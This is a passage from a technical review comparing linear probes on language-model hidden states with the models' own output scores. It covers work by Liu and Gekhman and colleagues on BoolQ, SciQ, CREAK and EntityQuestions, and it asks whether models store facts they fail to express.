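Some supervised probes also fail on negated statements. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics with Llama-2-7B, worked on four with Llama-3.1-8B, and worked on all six with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. A truth direction that also works for negated statements may therefore exist only in more capable models.

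### Six comparisons on GPT2-XL and GPT-J

Liu and colleagues used ordinary probes trained with labels, and their datasets are closer to factual questions. BoolQ's questions come from search queries. SciQ contains science exam questions, and they kept the correct answer and one wrong answer for each. CREAK consists of claims that people wrote to be true or false. The models were GPT2-XL (2019) and GPT-J (2021), both already old in 2023.

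For BoolQ and CREAK, Liu and colleagues compared the probabilities of the words "true" and "false". For SciQ, they compared those of the two answers. The probe was a logistic regression on the last hidden state of the final layer, after the model had processed the question together with an answer. They fitted it on each dataset's training questions and rescaled its scores for the two answers to add up to 1. They then combined the two methods:

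P(combined) = λ × P(probe) + (1 − λ) × P(model)

They chose the weight λ, between 0 and 1, using 500 separate questions from each dataset.

| Dataset and model | Model's own choice | Probe | Probe's lead | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, GPT2-XL | 61.8% | 62.9% | 1.1 | no gain |
| BoolQ, GPT-J | 61.8% | 62.5% | 0.7 | 62.7% |
| SciQ, GPT2-XL | 76.1% | 78.8% | 2.7 | 79.7% |
| SciQ, GPT-J | 84.1% | 88.6% | 4.5 | 90.5% |
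| CREAK, GPT2-XL | 51.1% | 63.5% | 12.4 | no gain |
| CREAK, GPT-J | 50.4% | 71.0% | 20.6 | 71.3% |

The probe leads every time, but by very different amounts. About 62% of BoolQ's questions have the answer "yes", so if Liu and colleagues kept that mix, always answering "yes" would do about as well as any method in those rows. The small gaps on BoolQ therefore don't mean that the models express what they have stored. SciQ is the best test of the three, because both methods do far better than guessing. The probe leads there by 2.7 and 4.5 points.

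### Three ways to disagree

A small gap can hide a lot of disagreement, because

probe's lead = share only the probe gets right − share only the model gets right

For GPT-J on SciQ, the probe is wrong on 11.4% of the questions and the model on 15.9%, a 4.5-point lead for the probe. If those errors were independent, only the probe would be right on 14.1% of the questions and only the model on 9.6%. Liu and colleagues found that on BoolQ and SciQ the model was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse.

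They sort the disagreements by how confident each method is. In the category they call confabulation, the model gives a wrong answer a high probability while the probe is close to undecided. This happens partly because the probe is better calibrated: when it gives answers a probability of 70%, about 70% of them are right. The model's own probabilities were reasonably calibrated on SciQ but poorly calibrated on the other two datasets. Accuracy counts a probe score of 0.55 for the right answer the same as 0.95, so a probe can gain accuracy from questions on which it is close to undecided, and those gains are weak evidence that the model has stored the answer.

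Heterogeneity means that the two methods do well on different questions. The probe is uncertain on some questions that the model answers correctly with high confidence, and vice versa, so combining them can help. If the model gives the right answer 0.9 and the probe gives it 0.4, the average is 0.65, and the combined score picks the right answer where the probe alone would have rejected it.

The remaining kind is confident contradiction, where the probe strongly favours the right answer and the model strongly favours the wrong one. Liu and colleagues give the example "Is Sting a police officer?", to which the model answers yes and the probe no. Sting is a musician who sang in a band called The Police. Earlier work had called such cases deception, and Liu and colleagues keep the word but say they don't attribute intention to the models. These cases come closest to the popular idea of a model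 that has the right answer and writes something else. They were rare on BoolQ and SciQ. Only CREAK had a substantial number, and the probe also made many errors on that dataset.

The combined score beat the probe in four of the six comparisons, by 0.2 to 1.9 points. On SciQ, the gains were 0.9 and 1.9 points, less than half the probe's leads over the model of 2.7 and 4.5 points, though Liu and colleagues describe them as nearly as large. Liu and colleagues also infer that the hidden states must hold some information in a form that a linear probe can't read. That doesn't necessarily follow, since the probe reads the hidden state after the answer and the model's probabilities come from earlier hidden states. A probe fitted on limited data may also miss information that a linear classifier could have used.

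Two papers from October 2026 measured how much hidden states add to output scores in newer models. Both used them to predict whether an answer is right, not to choose one. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, adding hidden states raised the AUC on multiple-choice questions by 0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* compared confidence estimates with and without hidden states for four models on BoolQ and ARC. Hidden states clearly improved the estimates in two of the eight cases, both on BoolQ, and the other six were inconclusive.

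### Why CREAK has the largest gap

GPT-J picks the right answer to 84.1% of the SciQ questions but scores 50.4% on CREAK, slightly below the much smaller GPT2-XL. Given its SciQ score, GPT-J probably has some information relevant to CREAK's everyday claims, and the prompt likely failed to elicit it. CREAK requires the model to mark claims as true or false, but GPT-J was trained only to continue text. On SciQ, it just has to give the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one.

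GPT-J may have answered "true" to nearly every claim, as Qwen3-0.6B answered YES to nearly all the logic problems. That would also produce many confident contradictions. If GPT-J gave "true" a probability of 0.9 every time, for example, every false claim that the probe confidently rejected would count as one. This is a guess, because Liu and colleagues don't report how often each model chose "true", but it would explain why the large gap and the confident contradictions occur on the same dataset.

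Liu and colleagues used a single prompt template for each experiment. They had tried other formats without seeing striking changes, but still thought it likely, especially for CREAK, that better prompts exist and would substantially change the pattern of disagreement. The 20.6-point gap is therefore between a trained probe and one way of prompting GPT-J, so it is a poor guide to how much the model stores but doesn't express.

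The probe's other advantage is its training data. To see how much this matters, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct question-answer pairs, which adjusts the model's own weights, and then read its choices directly. The probe on the original model was still 1.7 points more accurate on BoolQ, but the fine-tuned model was more accurate by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK. Fine-tuning raised the model's implied accuracy on CREAK from 51.1% to 67.5%.

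On two of the three datasets, the probe's lead disappears once the model is also fine-tuned on examples. But fine-tuning has an advantage, since it can change the whole model while the probe fits only one set of weights on top. It may have made GPT2-XL better at the task as well as taught it to express what it had already stored. Liu and colleagues don't report this comparison for GPT-J, which had the largest gap.

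### Newer models with three or four options

*Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* gives the most direct comparison on newer models. Its questions list three or four options in the prompt. The probe reads the hidden state at the end of the prompt and, like the model, picks one of the options, so one accuracy can still be subtracted from the other. Its benchmarks include MMLU, which covers school and university subjects, PubMedQA, which covers medical research, and BBQ, which tests for social stereotypes.

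| Benchmark | Qwen 2.5 7B | Probe's lead | Llama 3.1 8B | Probe's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 90.9% | 0.0 | 85.0% | +0.2 |
| MMLU, science and technology | 65.2% | +0.2 | 54.7% | +0.2 |
| MMLU, social sciences | 78.8% | +0.2 | 74.0% | −0.6 |
| MMLU, humanities | 59.9% | +2.6 | 58.6% | +3.4 |
| PubMedQA | 72.3% | −0.3 | 75.7% | 0.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 58.8% | +21.3 | 56.7% | +19.6 |
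| BBQ, age | 83.2% | +9.3 | 59.9% | +29.3 |
| BBQ, religion | 79.6% | +0.7 | 67.6% | +10.6 |

On the benchmarks that test knowledge, the gap has almost disappeared, except for about 3 points in the humanities. It is small even where the model makes many errors. Llama 3.1 8B gets 45% of the MMLU science and technology questions wrong, and the probe gets almost as many wrong.

The large gaps are on TruthfulQA and BBQ. On TruthfulQA, the probe also leads by 28.8 points for Mistral 7B, 22.2 for Qwen3 4B and 14.2 for Qwen3 14B, but a probe trained on that benchmark can learn to recognise the style of its true answers. About half of BBQ's questions don't give enough information to answer, so the right option is "undetermined". Llama 3.1 8B picks that option only 13 to 27% of the time, while the probes pick it 38 to 51% of the time. The paper attributes this to the models encoding the right answer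 but tending to give a definite one. But the probes, unlike the models, were trained on labels that show how often "undetermined" is right.

The way researchers read the model's choice can matter even more than the benchmark. In their early results, which appear to contradict the table, Armstrong and colleagues took the model's choice from the length-normalised probability of each answer's text, without listing the options in the prompt. Measured this way on ARC-Challenge, Qwen 2.5 7B was right 48% of the time, against 80.0% for their direction, and Llama 3.1 8B was right 46% of the time, against 59.0%. When the prompt lists the options, the same models score 90.9% and 85.0% in the table above, well ahead of the direction. The test sets may differ, but hardly by enough to explain a gain of about 40 points. In October 2026, Armstrong and colleagues retitled their paper *Do Hidden States Know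 More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*.

Two-option tests also leave out the case where a model has no relevant information. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) tested 16 open models on true statements, false statements and statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." A probe with only two labels must label that sentence true or false, and common probes often labeled such statements with high confidence. In some settings, these probes were also less accurate than asking the model.

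## Closed-book questions about people, books and products

A closed-book question gives the model no documents to consult and no options to choose from, so the model has to produce a name from what may be billions of possibilities. Gekhman and colleagues measured the gap on such questions by ranking the same long lists of candidate answers with a probe and with three output scores. The probe ranked them better for all three models and all four kinds of question. The size of its advantage is less clear, because they report it as a relative gap, which is four times as large for one model as for another.

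### K, K* and the test for hidden knowledge

Gekhman and colleagues split a fact into a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Volvo B58, manufacturer, Volvo Buses). The plausible answers are every way of naming any entity of the right type, here a company, and the correct ones name Volvo Buses. K for the fact is the share of pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer that are in the right order, averaged over all wordings of the question. K* is 1 only if every pair is in the right order for every wording.

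Within one question, K equals the AUC, except that a tie counts as half a success in the AUC and as a failure in K. K* is much stricter. If a question has one correct candidate and 200 incorrect ones, a single misordered pair gives a K of 0.995 and a K* of 0.

K describes a model together with a score, so one model can have a high K under one score and a low K under another. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts, by this definition, if

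average K of an internal score > highest average K of any external score + Δ

The margin Δ rules out differences that could easily be chance. A single internal score is enough to pass the test, but it must beat every possible function of the model's output probabilities, and nobody can try them all. Gekhman and colleagues used the answer likelihood, its length-normalised form and P(True) as external scores. They also had the models grade answers by writing a number, which worked poorly. Stronger external scores might well shrink the gap. On logic problems, Villuri and colleagues found that a probe's lead in AUC over an 8-billion-parameter model's own preference for YES or NO was only 0.008.

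### The questions

The questions come from EntityQuestions, a dataset that turns entries in Wikidata, a public database of facts, into questions with fixed wording. Gekhman and colleagues searched 24 relations for ones whose answers are hard to guess and have a clear level of detail. "Where was X born?" fails the second condition because a city, a region and a country could all be right. Five relations passed, but they dropped one, a person's child, to save computation, because it depends on much the same knowledge as a person's spouse.

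They removed questions with more than one gold answer and questions that contain the gold answer. The Volvo B58 question was kept because its gold answer is "Volvo Buses", not "Volvo". They then drew 500 questions per relation, removed those with labelling problems and set aside a tenth to choose the probe's layer. That left 1,770 test questions for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 1,683 for Mistral-7B-Instruct and 1,735 for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct.

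| Relation | Wording of the question | Answers accepted by the judge that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Spouse | Who is X married to? | 96.4% |
| Author | Who is the author of X? | 94.0% |
| Manufacturer | Which company is X produced by? | 90.8% |
| Record label | What music label is X represented by? | 100% |

### The candidate answers

Gekhman and colleagues took the candidate answers to each question from the model itself, using one greedy answer and 1,000 samples at temperature 1. Listing every plausible answer to a question about someone's spouse would be impossible, since there are about 8.2 billion people. Random names would be little use because almost any scoring method can rule them out, whereas sampling from the model produces tempting errors such as "BMW". More samples would have added little. For Mistral's answers about authors, the last 200 samples increased the total probability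 covered by only 0.003.

Many samples are duplicates, and each distinct wording counts once. Based on the totals for spouses, the average question had between 220 and 250 different answers.

For 64% of the questions, the gold answer wasn't among the samples and was added to the candidates. For more than half of the questions, no sample was correct, so the added gold answer was the only correct candidate.

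This way of building the list makes K for the answer likelihood lower than it would be over all plausible answers. The wrong candidates are on the list because the model gives them enough probability to turn up in 1,000 samples, while the gold answer is included however improbable it is. The list leaves out plausible wrong answers that are less probable, which the gold answer would have scored higher than. P(True) doesn't have this disadvantage, so the probe's lead over P(True) is better evidence than its lead over the answer likelihood.

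### Checking the judge

Answers that exactly matched the gold answer counted as correct. For the rest, Gekhman and colleagues used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct as the judge, because it is larger than the three models and comes from a different family. Asking it only for a verdict didn't work well enough, so they gave it a fixed series of steps. For a spouse question, the judge checks that the gold answer is a person, that the proposed answer is a person, and whether they are the same person, and then rechecks its conclusion.

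The researchers reviewed 1,080 of the judge's verdicts by hand, half acceptances and half rejections. For spouses, 129 of the 135 accepted answers were right, and adding the exact matches gives the 96.4% in the table. The judge did worst on manufacturers, where about one in eleven accepted answers was wrong. The judge's overall accuracy was above 99.7% for every relation, but that figure means little when nearly all the answers are wrong.

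Gekhman and colleagues checked 540 rejected answers and found that none were correct. But the judge rejected 311,324 answers about spouses alone, and finding no errors among 540 is compatible with an error rate of up to about 0.6%. At that rate, the judge would have missed some 1,700 correct answers, compared with roughly 3,400 that it found, so the check can't rule out that it missed a third of the correct answers. The error rate is unlikely to be that high, because most of the rejected answers plainly name someone else. Gekhman and colleagues expect the judge to be slightly short of perfect.

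Such errors have little effect on K, since one wrong label among a few hundred candidates changes few pairs, but a single wrong label can flip K*. This is one reason K is the main measure.

### Training the probe

Gekhman and colleagues trained one probe per model for all four relations, using 2,000 questions, 500 per relation, from the separate training split of EntityQuestions. They kept only questions where the model's greedy answer exactly matched the gold answer. For each, they sampled 200 more answers at temperature 2, had the judge label them, and picked one wrong answer at random. The training set thus had 4,000 answers, one right and one wrong for each question. To get the hidden states, they fed each answer to the model, formatted as if the model had just written it.

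A probe trained on the model's ordinary successes and failures could do well just by recognising easy questions. Here both answers are to the same question, which the model can answer correctly, so the probe has to tell the two answers apart.

Other researchers have paired gold answers with invented wrong ones. The model usually gives an invented answer a very low probability, so a probe might learn how likely an answer is rather than whether it is correct. Gekhman and colleagues took their wrong answers from the model to avoid this, but the problem partly remains. In their training pairs, the right answer is always the greedy one and the wrong one comes from a setting that favours unlikely tokens, so the right answer is almost always more probable. A probe that had learned only likelihood would therefore fit these data well. But it would also rank the test answers much as the answer likelihood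 does, and the actual probe ranks them considerably better. If this flaw affected the measured gap, it probably made it smaller.

The result doesn't depend much on the other details. Training on half as many questions gave nearly the same performance, and separate probes for each relation led to similar conclusions. It also made little difference whether the hidden state came from a text in which the model answers the question or one in which it judges a proposed answer.

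### Counting the pairs for the Volvo B58

With two correct candidates for the Volvo B58 question and four incorrect ones, there are 2 × 4 = 8 pairs. These are the wrong answers that each correct answer outscores with Gemma:

| Score | "Volvo Buses" outscores | "Volvo" outscores | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer likelihood | none | BMW Group, BMW engines, Stellantis | 3/8 = 0.375 |
| Length-normalised likelihood | none | BMW engines, Stellantis | 2/8 = 0.25 |
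| P(True) | BMW, BMW engines, Stellantis | BMW engines, Stellantis | 5/8 = 0.625 |
| Probe | all four | all four | 8/8 = 1 |

P(True) gives "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the same score, and the pair counts as a failure. Counting the tie as half a point, as the AUC does, would give 5.5 out of 8. P(True) is especially prone to ties when a model is very confident, because the scores then cluster near 1 or 0.

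The probe's perfect result depends partly on a small margin. It scores "Volvo" at 0.080 and "BMW Group" at 0.065. If "BMW Group" had scored 0.081, K would have been 7/8 and K* would have been 0.

K also doesn't reflect the probe's low score for its top answer, "Volvo Buses", which is only 0.465. The score may be low because the probe was trained only on questions that the model had answered correctly, and the model gets this one wrong. Even so, Gekhman and colleagues' description of a K of 1 as perfect knowledge seems too strong for a case like this. Using the hidden states, the probe scores the right answer above each of the wrong ones, but it wouldn't classify that answer as correct on its own.

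The count also depends on how many wordings of each company the list includes. Three of the four wrong answers are versions of BMW, so confusing Volvo with BMW can put up to six pairs in the wrong order. If the only wrong answers were "BMW" and "Stellantis", P(True) would order three of the four pairs correctly, and the probe's relative lead over it would fall from 60% to 33%. If "Volvo Buses" were also the only correct answer, P(True) would order both remaining pairs correctly and the probe would have no lead. Some of this evens out over hundreds of questions, but a model that phrases the same mistake in many ways will still have a lower K than one that always phrases it the same way.

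### The probe wins in all twelve settings

The probe had a higher average K and K* than the best external score in all twelve settings (three models, each tested on four relations). To test whether chance could explain this, Gekhman and colleagues divided the questions in each setting into 50 groups of eight or nine, calculated the averages for the probe and the external score in each group, and compared them with a paired t-test. All the differences were significant at the 5% level.

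P(True) was the best external score in all twelve cases. The models are therefore better at judging answers than their probabilities of generating those answers suggest, even when measured without access to hidden states. The likelihood scores did worse, as expected from how the candidate lists were built, but the lists' construction can't explain the probe's lead over P(True).

The relative gap between the probe and the best external score averages 40% across the three models. It is 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama, which implies about 49% for Mistral if the average weights the models equally.

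### From relative gaps to points

Gekhman and colleagues' abstract on Google Research's website calls the result an "average gap of 40%", without the word "relative". A reader could easily take this to mean 40 percentage points, which is impossible here. K can't exceed 1, so a relative gap of 40% requires an external K of at most 1/1.4, or 0.71, and the difference is then at most 29 points. In general,

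largest possible gap in K = relative gap / (1 + relative gap)

If the best external score were no better than random ordering, with a K of 0.5, a relative gap of 40% would be a difference of 20 points. The same calculations for each model give:

| Model | Relative gap | Gap in points if external K is 0.5 | Largest possible gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 14% | 7 | 12 |
| Mistral-7B | about 49% | about 25 | about 33 |
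| Gemma-2-9B | 57% | 29 | 36 |

So if P(True) is at least as good as random ordering, the gap is about 29 to 36 points for Gemma and about 7 to 12 for Llama. These differences are still large, particularly for Gemma, but a reader who sees only "57%" cannot tell whether K rose from 0.3 to 0.47 or from 0.6 to 0.94.

Another drawback of averaging relative gaps is that settings with a low external K dominate the average. Suppose K rises from 0.2 to 0.4 in one setting and from 0.8 to 0.9 in another. The relative gaps are 100% and 12.5%, which average 56%. But the average K rises from 0.50 to 0.65, an increase of only 30%.

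Leaving out easy questions also increases the relative gap. Gekhman and colleagues discarded about 8% of the questions because every sampled answer was correct, which left no pairs to compare. They note that they could have given these questions a K of 1. If the probe had a K of 0.70 on the remaining questions and the best external score had 0.50, including the easy questions would raise the scores to 0.72 and 0.54 and reduce the relative gap from 40% to 34%.

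### Why Gemma's gap is four times Llama's

All three models are about equally accurate when they generate answers with greedy decoding. Llama is right on 22.1% of the questions, Mistral on 18.8% and Gemma on 22.7%, so Gemma's large gap doesn't come from getting more answers wrong.

Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the gap varies between models because of differences in training data, training methods or architecture, but they don't test any of these. Their results point more specifically to how well each model judges answers when asked. Llama's gap is small because its P(True) is good, and its probe has a much larger lead over the two likelihood scores. The 14% gap therefore shows only that asking Llama about each answer brings out most of what the probe can find, not that Llama readily writes what it has stored.

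The prompts may also affect the gaps. Llama and Mistral got a general instruction in the system prompt, followed by the question, and could reply "None" if they couldn't answer. Gemma has no system prompt, and joining the instruction and question worked poorly, so it got a shorter prompt without that option. But for P(True), Gekhman and colleagues did join the two for Gemma. If that worked poorly there too, it would lower Gemma's external K and widen its gap. They say that they did not optimise the wording for answering questions and that a carefully written instruction might do significantly better.

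A large gap in K doesn't lead to more correct answers, either. When the probe picks the best of the sampled answers, Gemma gains the least accuracy of the three models.

### What the comparison leaves open

The definition of K averages over all wordings of a question, but the study uses only the original wording, because each extra one would need its own samples, labels and scores. The results therefore can't show whether the probe's ranking would hold if the question were reworded, or whether another wording would have led the model to write the right answer. K* is also easier to achieve than under the full definition, because the model needs a perfect ranking for only one wording.

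The probe was trained on 4,000 labelled answers, while the external scores used no labels. The labels can't have taught the probe the test facts directly, because Gekhman and colleagues removed the test questions from the training data, and a linear probe can't store who someone is married to if that person never appeared in its training data. But labels can be used to improve how a score weighs the evidence it has. A fairer comparison, which they did not report, would use the same labels for the external scores too, for instance by fitting a classifier on all three. The result would still be an external score under their definition, because it would use only output probabilities.

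Ranking one object correctly is also a narrow definition of knowing a fact. Gekhman and colleagues point out that K ignores related facts, although someone who knows that Paris is the capital of France should also know that Paris is in France.

### Other and larger models

*LUMOS* comes closest to repeating the comparison on larger models. It covers OLMo 2, a family of open models with public training data, at 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. The researchers had another model write multiple-choice questions about passages from that data, to be sure that the OLMo 2 models had been trained on the facts. The table shows their results for passages from the web and Wikipedia, with the question alone and with five example questions in the prompt.

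| Size | Model's accuracy | Probe | Probe's lead | Accuracy with five examples | Probe | Probe's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 70.1% | 83.3% | +13.2 | 76.0% | 81.5% | +5.5 |
| 13B | 74.3% | 82.5% | +8.2 | 75.1% | 83.6% | +8.5 |
| 32B | 80.2% | 78.3% | −1.9 | 79.9% | 85.3% | +5.4 |

The researchers conclude that the gap narrows as models grow. They also warn that the two percentages aren't directly comparable. The model picks one of four options, so guessing would give 25%, while the probe separates correct answers from incorrect ones. The size of the gap therefore means little, but its change across model sizes is more informative.

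Without examples in the prompt, the probe's lead over generated answers disappears as models get larger, though about a third of that change comes from the probe getting less accurate. With five examples, the lead shows no trend with model size. The pattern is clearer for entities that occur only once in the training data. For these, the lead falls from 31 points to 21 and then 16 without examples, but is 16 points at every size with them. This suggests that the smallest model's extra gap came mostly from how the researchers asked the question, and that larger models depend less on examples in the prompt. It doesn't show that larger models' answers reflect more of their stored knowledge when the prompt includes examples.

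*Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (2026) tested 18 open models on mythology. In all five model families that came in more than one size, the gap between probe and output shrank with size but did not close. For Llama 3 models, going from 1.2 to 8 billion parameters raised the best probe's score from 0.79 to 0.88 and the share of correct outputs from 0.09 to 0.25. The gap fell only slightly in points, from 70 to 63, but as a percentage of the share of correct outputs it fell from nearly 780% to about 250%. Both measures describe the data fairly, so anyone claiming that the gap shrinks with size needs to state how they measured it.

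For much larger models, the evidence comes from tests without probes. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-32B and two of Google's Gemini 2.5 models on 1,000 new questions drawn from the same four relations. These models can write a long passage of reasoning before they answer, and each was tested with this reasoning switched on and off. With it off, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 45.7% of the questions correctly, about twice the rate of the three smaller models. Accuracy rose to 55.4% when the researchers replaced the model's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated over and over, which contains no information about the question.

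Reasoning produced larger relative gains in the weaker models, which the researchers take as a sign that these models have more hidden knowledge. The inference is plausible but indirect. Their measure divides the gain by the model's accuracy without reasoning, so it favours models that start with low accuracy, as a relative gap in K also does.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) reached a similar view of the strongest models in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* They sorted errors by whether the model hadn't stored the fact or had stored it but failed to recall it. The strongest models had stored nearly all the facts in the benchmark but still often failed to recall them. The researchers inferred both storage and recall from what the models wrote, so the result supports the idea that models store facts they fail to write, but doesn't show that a probe could find those facts.

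## Correct answers that sampling almost never produces

Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each closed-book question, and for more than half of the questions none of them was correct. When they manually added the gold answer to the candidates, the probe sometimes ranked it above every answer the model had generated. They regard this as the extreme case of hidden knowledge, in which the hidden states identify an answer that the model almost never generates. That interpretation depends on how improbable these answers are, and on whether the probe ranks them highly because they are correct or only because they differ from the model's own answers.

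### Four percentages

Four easily confused figures describe this result. Each is a share of all test questions, averaged over the three models.

| What happened | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| The gold answer, in the database's wording, was missing from the samples | 64% |
| No correct answer in any wording was among the samples | 56% |
| The probe ranked a missing gold answer above every wrong candidate | 9% |
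| The same, where no sample was correct and the gold answer's likelihood was below 0.01 | 7.2% |

The last figure amounts to about 125 questions per model. This is 13% of the questions without a correct sample, so on most of those questions the probe still ranked a wrong answer above the right one. But 13% is far above chance. With more than 200 candidates on a typical list, a random ranking would put the gold answer first less than 0.5% of the time.

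Gemma never generated "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 samples for the Volvo B58 question, but the question isn't part of the 7.2% because Gemma did generate "Volvo", which also counts as correct.

### What 1,000 samples can miss

If the model writes an answer with probability p, then

chance that n samples all miss it = (1 − p)ⁿ

| Probability of the answer | Chance that 1,000 samples miss it | Samples needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
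|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.004% | 300 |
| 0.003 | 5% | 1,000 |
| 0.001 | 37% | 3,000 |
| 0.0001 | 90% | 30,000 |
| 0.00001 | 99% | 300,000 |

An answer missing from 1,000 samples probably has a probability below about 0.003. An answer with a probability of 0.001 would be missing more than a third of the time, and another 2,000 samples would probably include it. Gekhman and colleagues don't report how far below 0.01 the likelihoods fall, so the 7.2% may include some answers that the model would write once in a thousand attempts and others that it would write once in a billion.

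"Volvo Buses" is one of the very improbable correct answers. Its length-normalised likelihood rounds to 0.001, so it is below 0.0015. Because the answer has at least two tokens, its full likelihood is below 0.0015², or about 2 in a million. Gemma would need more than 400,000 samples, on average, to generate it once.

Requiring a likelihood below 0.01 lowers the figure from 9% to 7.2%. It should remove practically no questions, because an answer with a likelihood of 0.01 or more should almost never be missing from 1,000 samples. The likely reason for the drop is that the 9% includes questions like the Volvo one, where the model had sampled a different correct wording.

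Another of their results supports this explanation. If no sample is correct and the added gold answer ranks first, the probe's top pick changes from wrong to right, so adding gold answers should raise top-pick accuracy by at least the share of such questions. Accuracy rises by 8.3 points, so at most 8.3% of questions can fit the strict description. The same reasoning gives upper limits of 9.1% for Llama, 11.9% for Mistral and only 3.9% for Gemma, which has the largest relative gap in K.

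### Why K* rises for the probe and not for the likelihood

When none of the samples is correct, there are no pairs of correct and wrong answers to compare, and Gekhman and colleagues set K and K* to 0. Adding the gold answer creates one pair with each wrong candidate, and K* rises to 1 only if the gold answer scores higher than every wrong candidate.

When answers are scored by likelihood, a correct answer that was never sampled has almost no chance of ranking first. If 1,000 samples contain 230 different answers, the most common one must appear at least five times, and usually appears far more often. The gold answer didn't appear, so its likelihood is almost certainly lower. Adding it didn't raise K* for the likelihood in any of the twelve settings, and lowered it in seven. K* falls when the model has already sampled another correct wording that outranks all the wrong answers, which gives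 a K* of 1. The database's wording of the gold answer is much less likely, so adding it places a correct answer below some of the wrong ones.

K is less strict, and it rises for both scores, though much more for the probe. In 97% of the cases where K rose for the likelihood, no sample had been correct, so K started at 0 and scoring the gold answer above just one wrong candidate was enough to raise it. This is easy because a list of hundreds of answers includes some very improbable ones that were sampled by chance.

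Because of how the candidates were chosen, the contrast in K* isn't evidence that the probe is better than the likelihood. The informative result is that K* rises at all for the probe. P(True) would again be a fairer comparison, but Gekhman and colleagues report the effect of adding the gold answer only for the likelihood and the probe. Asking the model directly whether an answer is correct might therefore identify some of the correct answers that sampling almost never produces.

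### Whether the inserted answer gives itself away

The gold answer comes from Wikidata, while the model wrote all the wrong candidates. A probe could use that difference to pick out the gold answer without any information about the fact. Wikidata names are tidy and complete, whereas sampled answers can be oddly worded, and the models occasionally added an explanation after the name.

The probe's training makes this concern more serious. Its correct examples all matched the database's wording, while its wrong examples came from high-temperature sampling, which produces more unusual text. The probe may therefore have learned partly to prefer names that look like database entries.

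A probe may also respond to whether a name refers to anything real. A model that doesn't know who married an obscure politician may invent a name, while the gold answer is always a real person. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* includes a task where the label depends on whether an identifier exists in a fixed database. For a Qwen model, the identifier alone predicted the label with an AUC of 0.98, so the hidden states could add little.

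One reason to doubt the objection is that the probe ranked the inserted answer first on only about one in eight of the questions without a correct sample. It would have done so far more often if the answer's form reliably gave it away. Another is that the inserted answers are very improbable, so to the extent that the probe learned from its training pairs to favor likely answers, it should have ranked them low.

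A control experiment could settle this. For each question, it would insert a wrong answer from the same database that the model also never sampled, and count how often the probe ranks that answer first. The wrong answers could come from the gold answers to other questions. If each name serves once as a right answer and once as a wrong one, its form and its existence can't explain any difference in how often the probe ranks right and wrong answers first. The wrong name should also be plausible for the question, for example a spouse from the right country and century, or the probe could reject it too easily. If wrong insertions came first on 6% of questions, most of the 7.2% would be an artefact, but if they came first on only 0.5%, the result would stand.

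Gekhman and colleagues don't report this control, and no one else appears to have run it. Villuri and colleagues used the same idea on a different task, in which an ant follows a list of moves on a grid and the model judges whether a proposed final position is correct. Each false position was the correct final position for another list, and a probe given only the proposed position had an AUC of exactly 0.5. On their logic problems, which don't have this safeguard, a probe given the conclusion without the premises had an AUC of 0.817, compared with 0.962 with the premises. They discuss the hidden-knowledge result but don't test factual questions.

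The BEAR benchmark, as *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) describes it, supplies both the true answer and plausible wrong ones, so the model writes none of them. It puts each answer into the same sentence, such as "Balach Marri died in Afghanistan", and ranks the sentences by the likelihood the model assigns them. This removes most of the difference in form between the answers, but it tests the model's output rather than its hidden states.

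Experiments in which the model writes the answer itself avoid the problem. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman and colleagues measured how often at least one of up to 100 samples is correct. Switching on reasoning raised this share for all three models and both datasets, and nearly doubled it in some cases, such as Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of 1,000 hard factual questions. So some correct answers that rarely or never appear without reasoning appear with it. But an answer with a probability of 0.01 per sample is missing from 100 samples about 37% of the time, so many of these answers may be much more probable than "Volvo Buses". The experiments also didn't include a probe, so they don't show whether the hidden states had ranked the same answers first.

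Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 models had stored 95 to 98% of the facts in their benchmark but couldn't recall 25 to 33% without reasoning. They counted a fact as recalled only if the model answered four versions of the question correctly in more than half of the samples. A model can fail that test and still write the right answer quite often, so these percentages don't estimate how many answers sampling never produces.

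### Reading the first token from the middle layers

Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, compare the right answer with other answers from the same dataset. This is the closest study to the missing control, although it covers only the first token of the answer. The questions come from PopQA, which is built from subject-relation-object facts and lists several accepted wordings for each answer. They tested eight Llama, Qwen2.5 and Mistral models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion. Each model got 500 questions, with three worked examples in the prompt, and answered between 11% and 28% correctly.

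A question counts as a failure if the first token of the gold answer isn't the model's top-ranked token among those that contain a letter or digit. This is a much weaker condition than the answer being absent from 1,000 samples, because it includes questions where the right token ranks a close second.

For each failure, Ruscio and Thompson tried three methods of reading the right token from hidden states between 40% and 90% of the way through the layers. The logit lens multiplies a middle-layer hidden state by the model's output matrix, as if it were the final one. The tuned reader converts the middle-layer hidden state into an estimate of the final one, using a linear map fitted without any answers. The trained probe learns from labelled examples to score the right token above decoys.

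The decoys are the first tokens of up to eight other answers to questions about the same relation. The right token counts as readable if its highest score across these layers beats every decoy's highest score. With eight decoys and random scores, the right token would pass this test one time in nine, or 11%. As a control, Ruscio and Thompson trained a probe with a randomly chosen candidate labelled as right, and its pass rate was close to 11%.

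| Model | Logit lens | Tuned reader | Trained probe | Probe with random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
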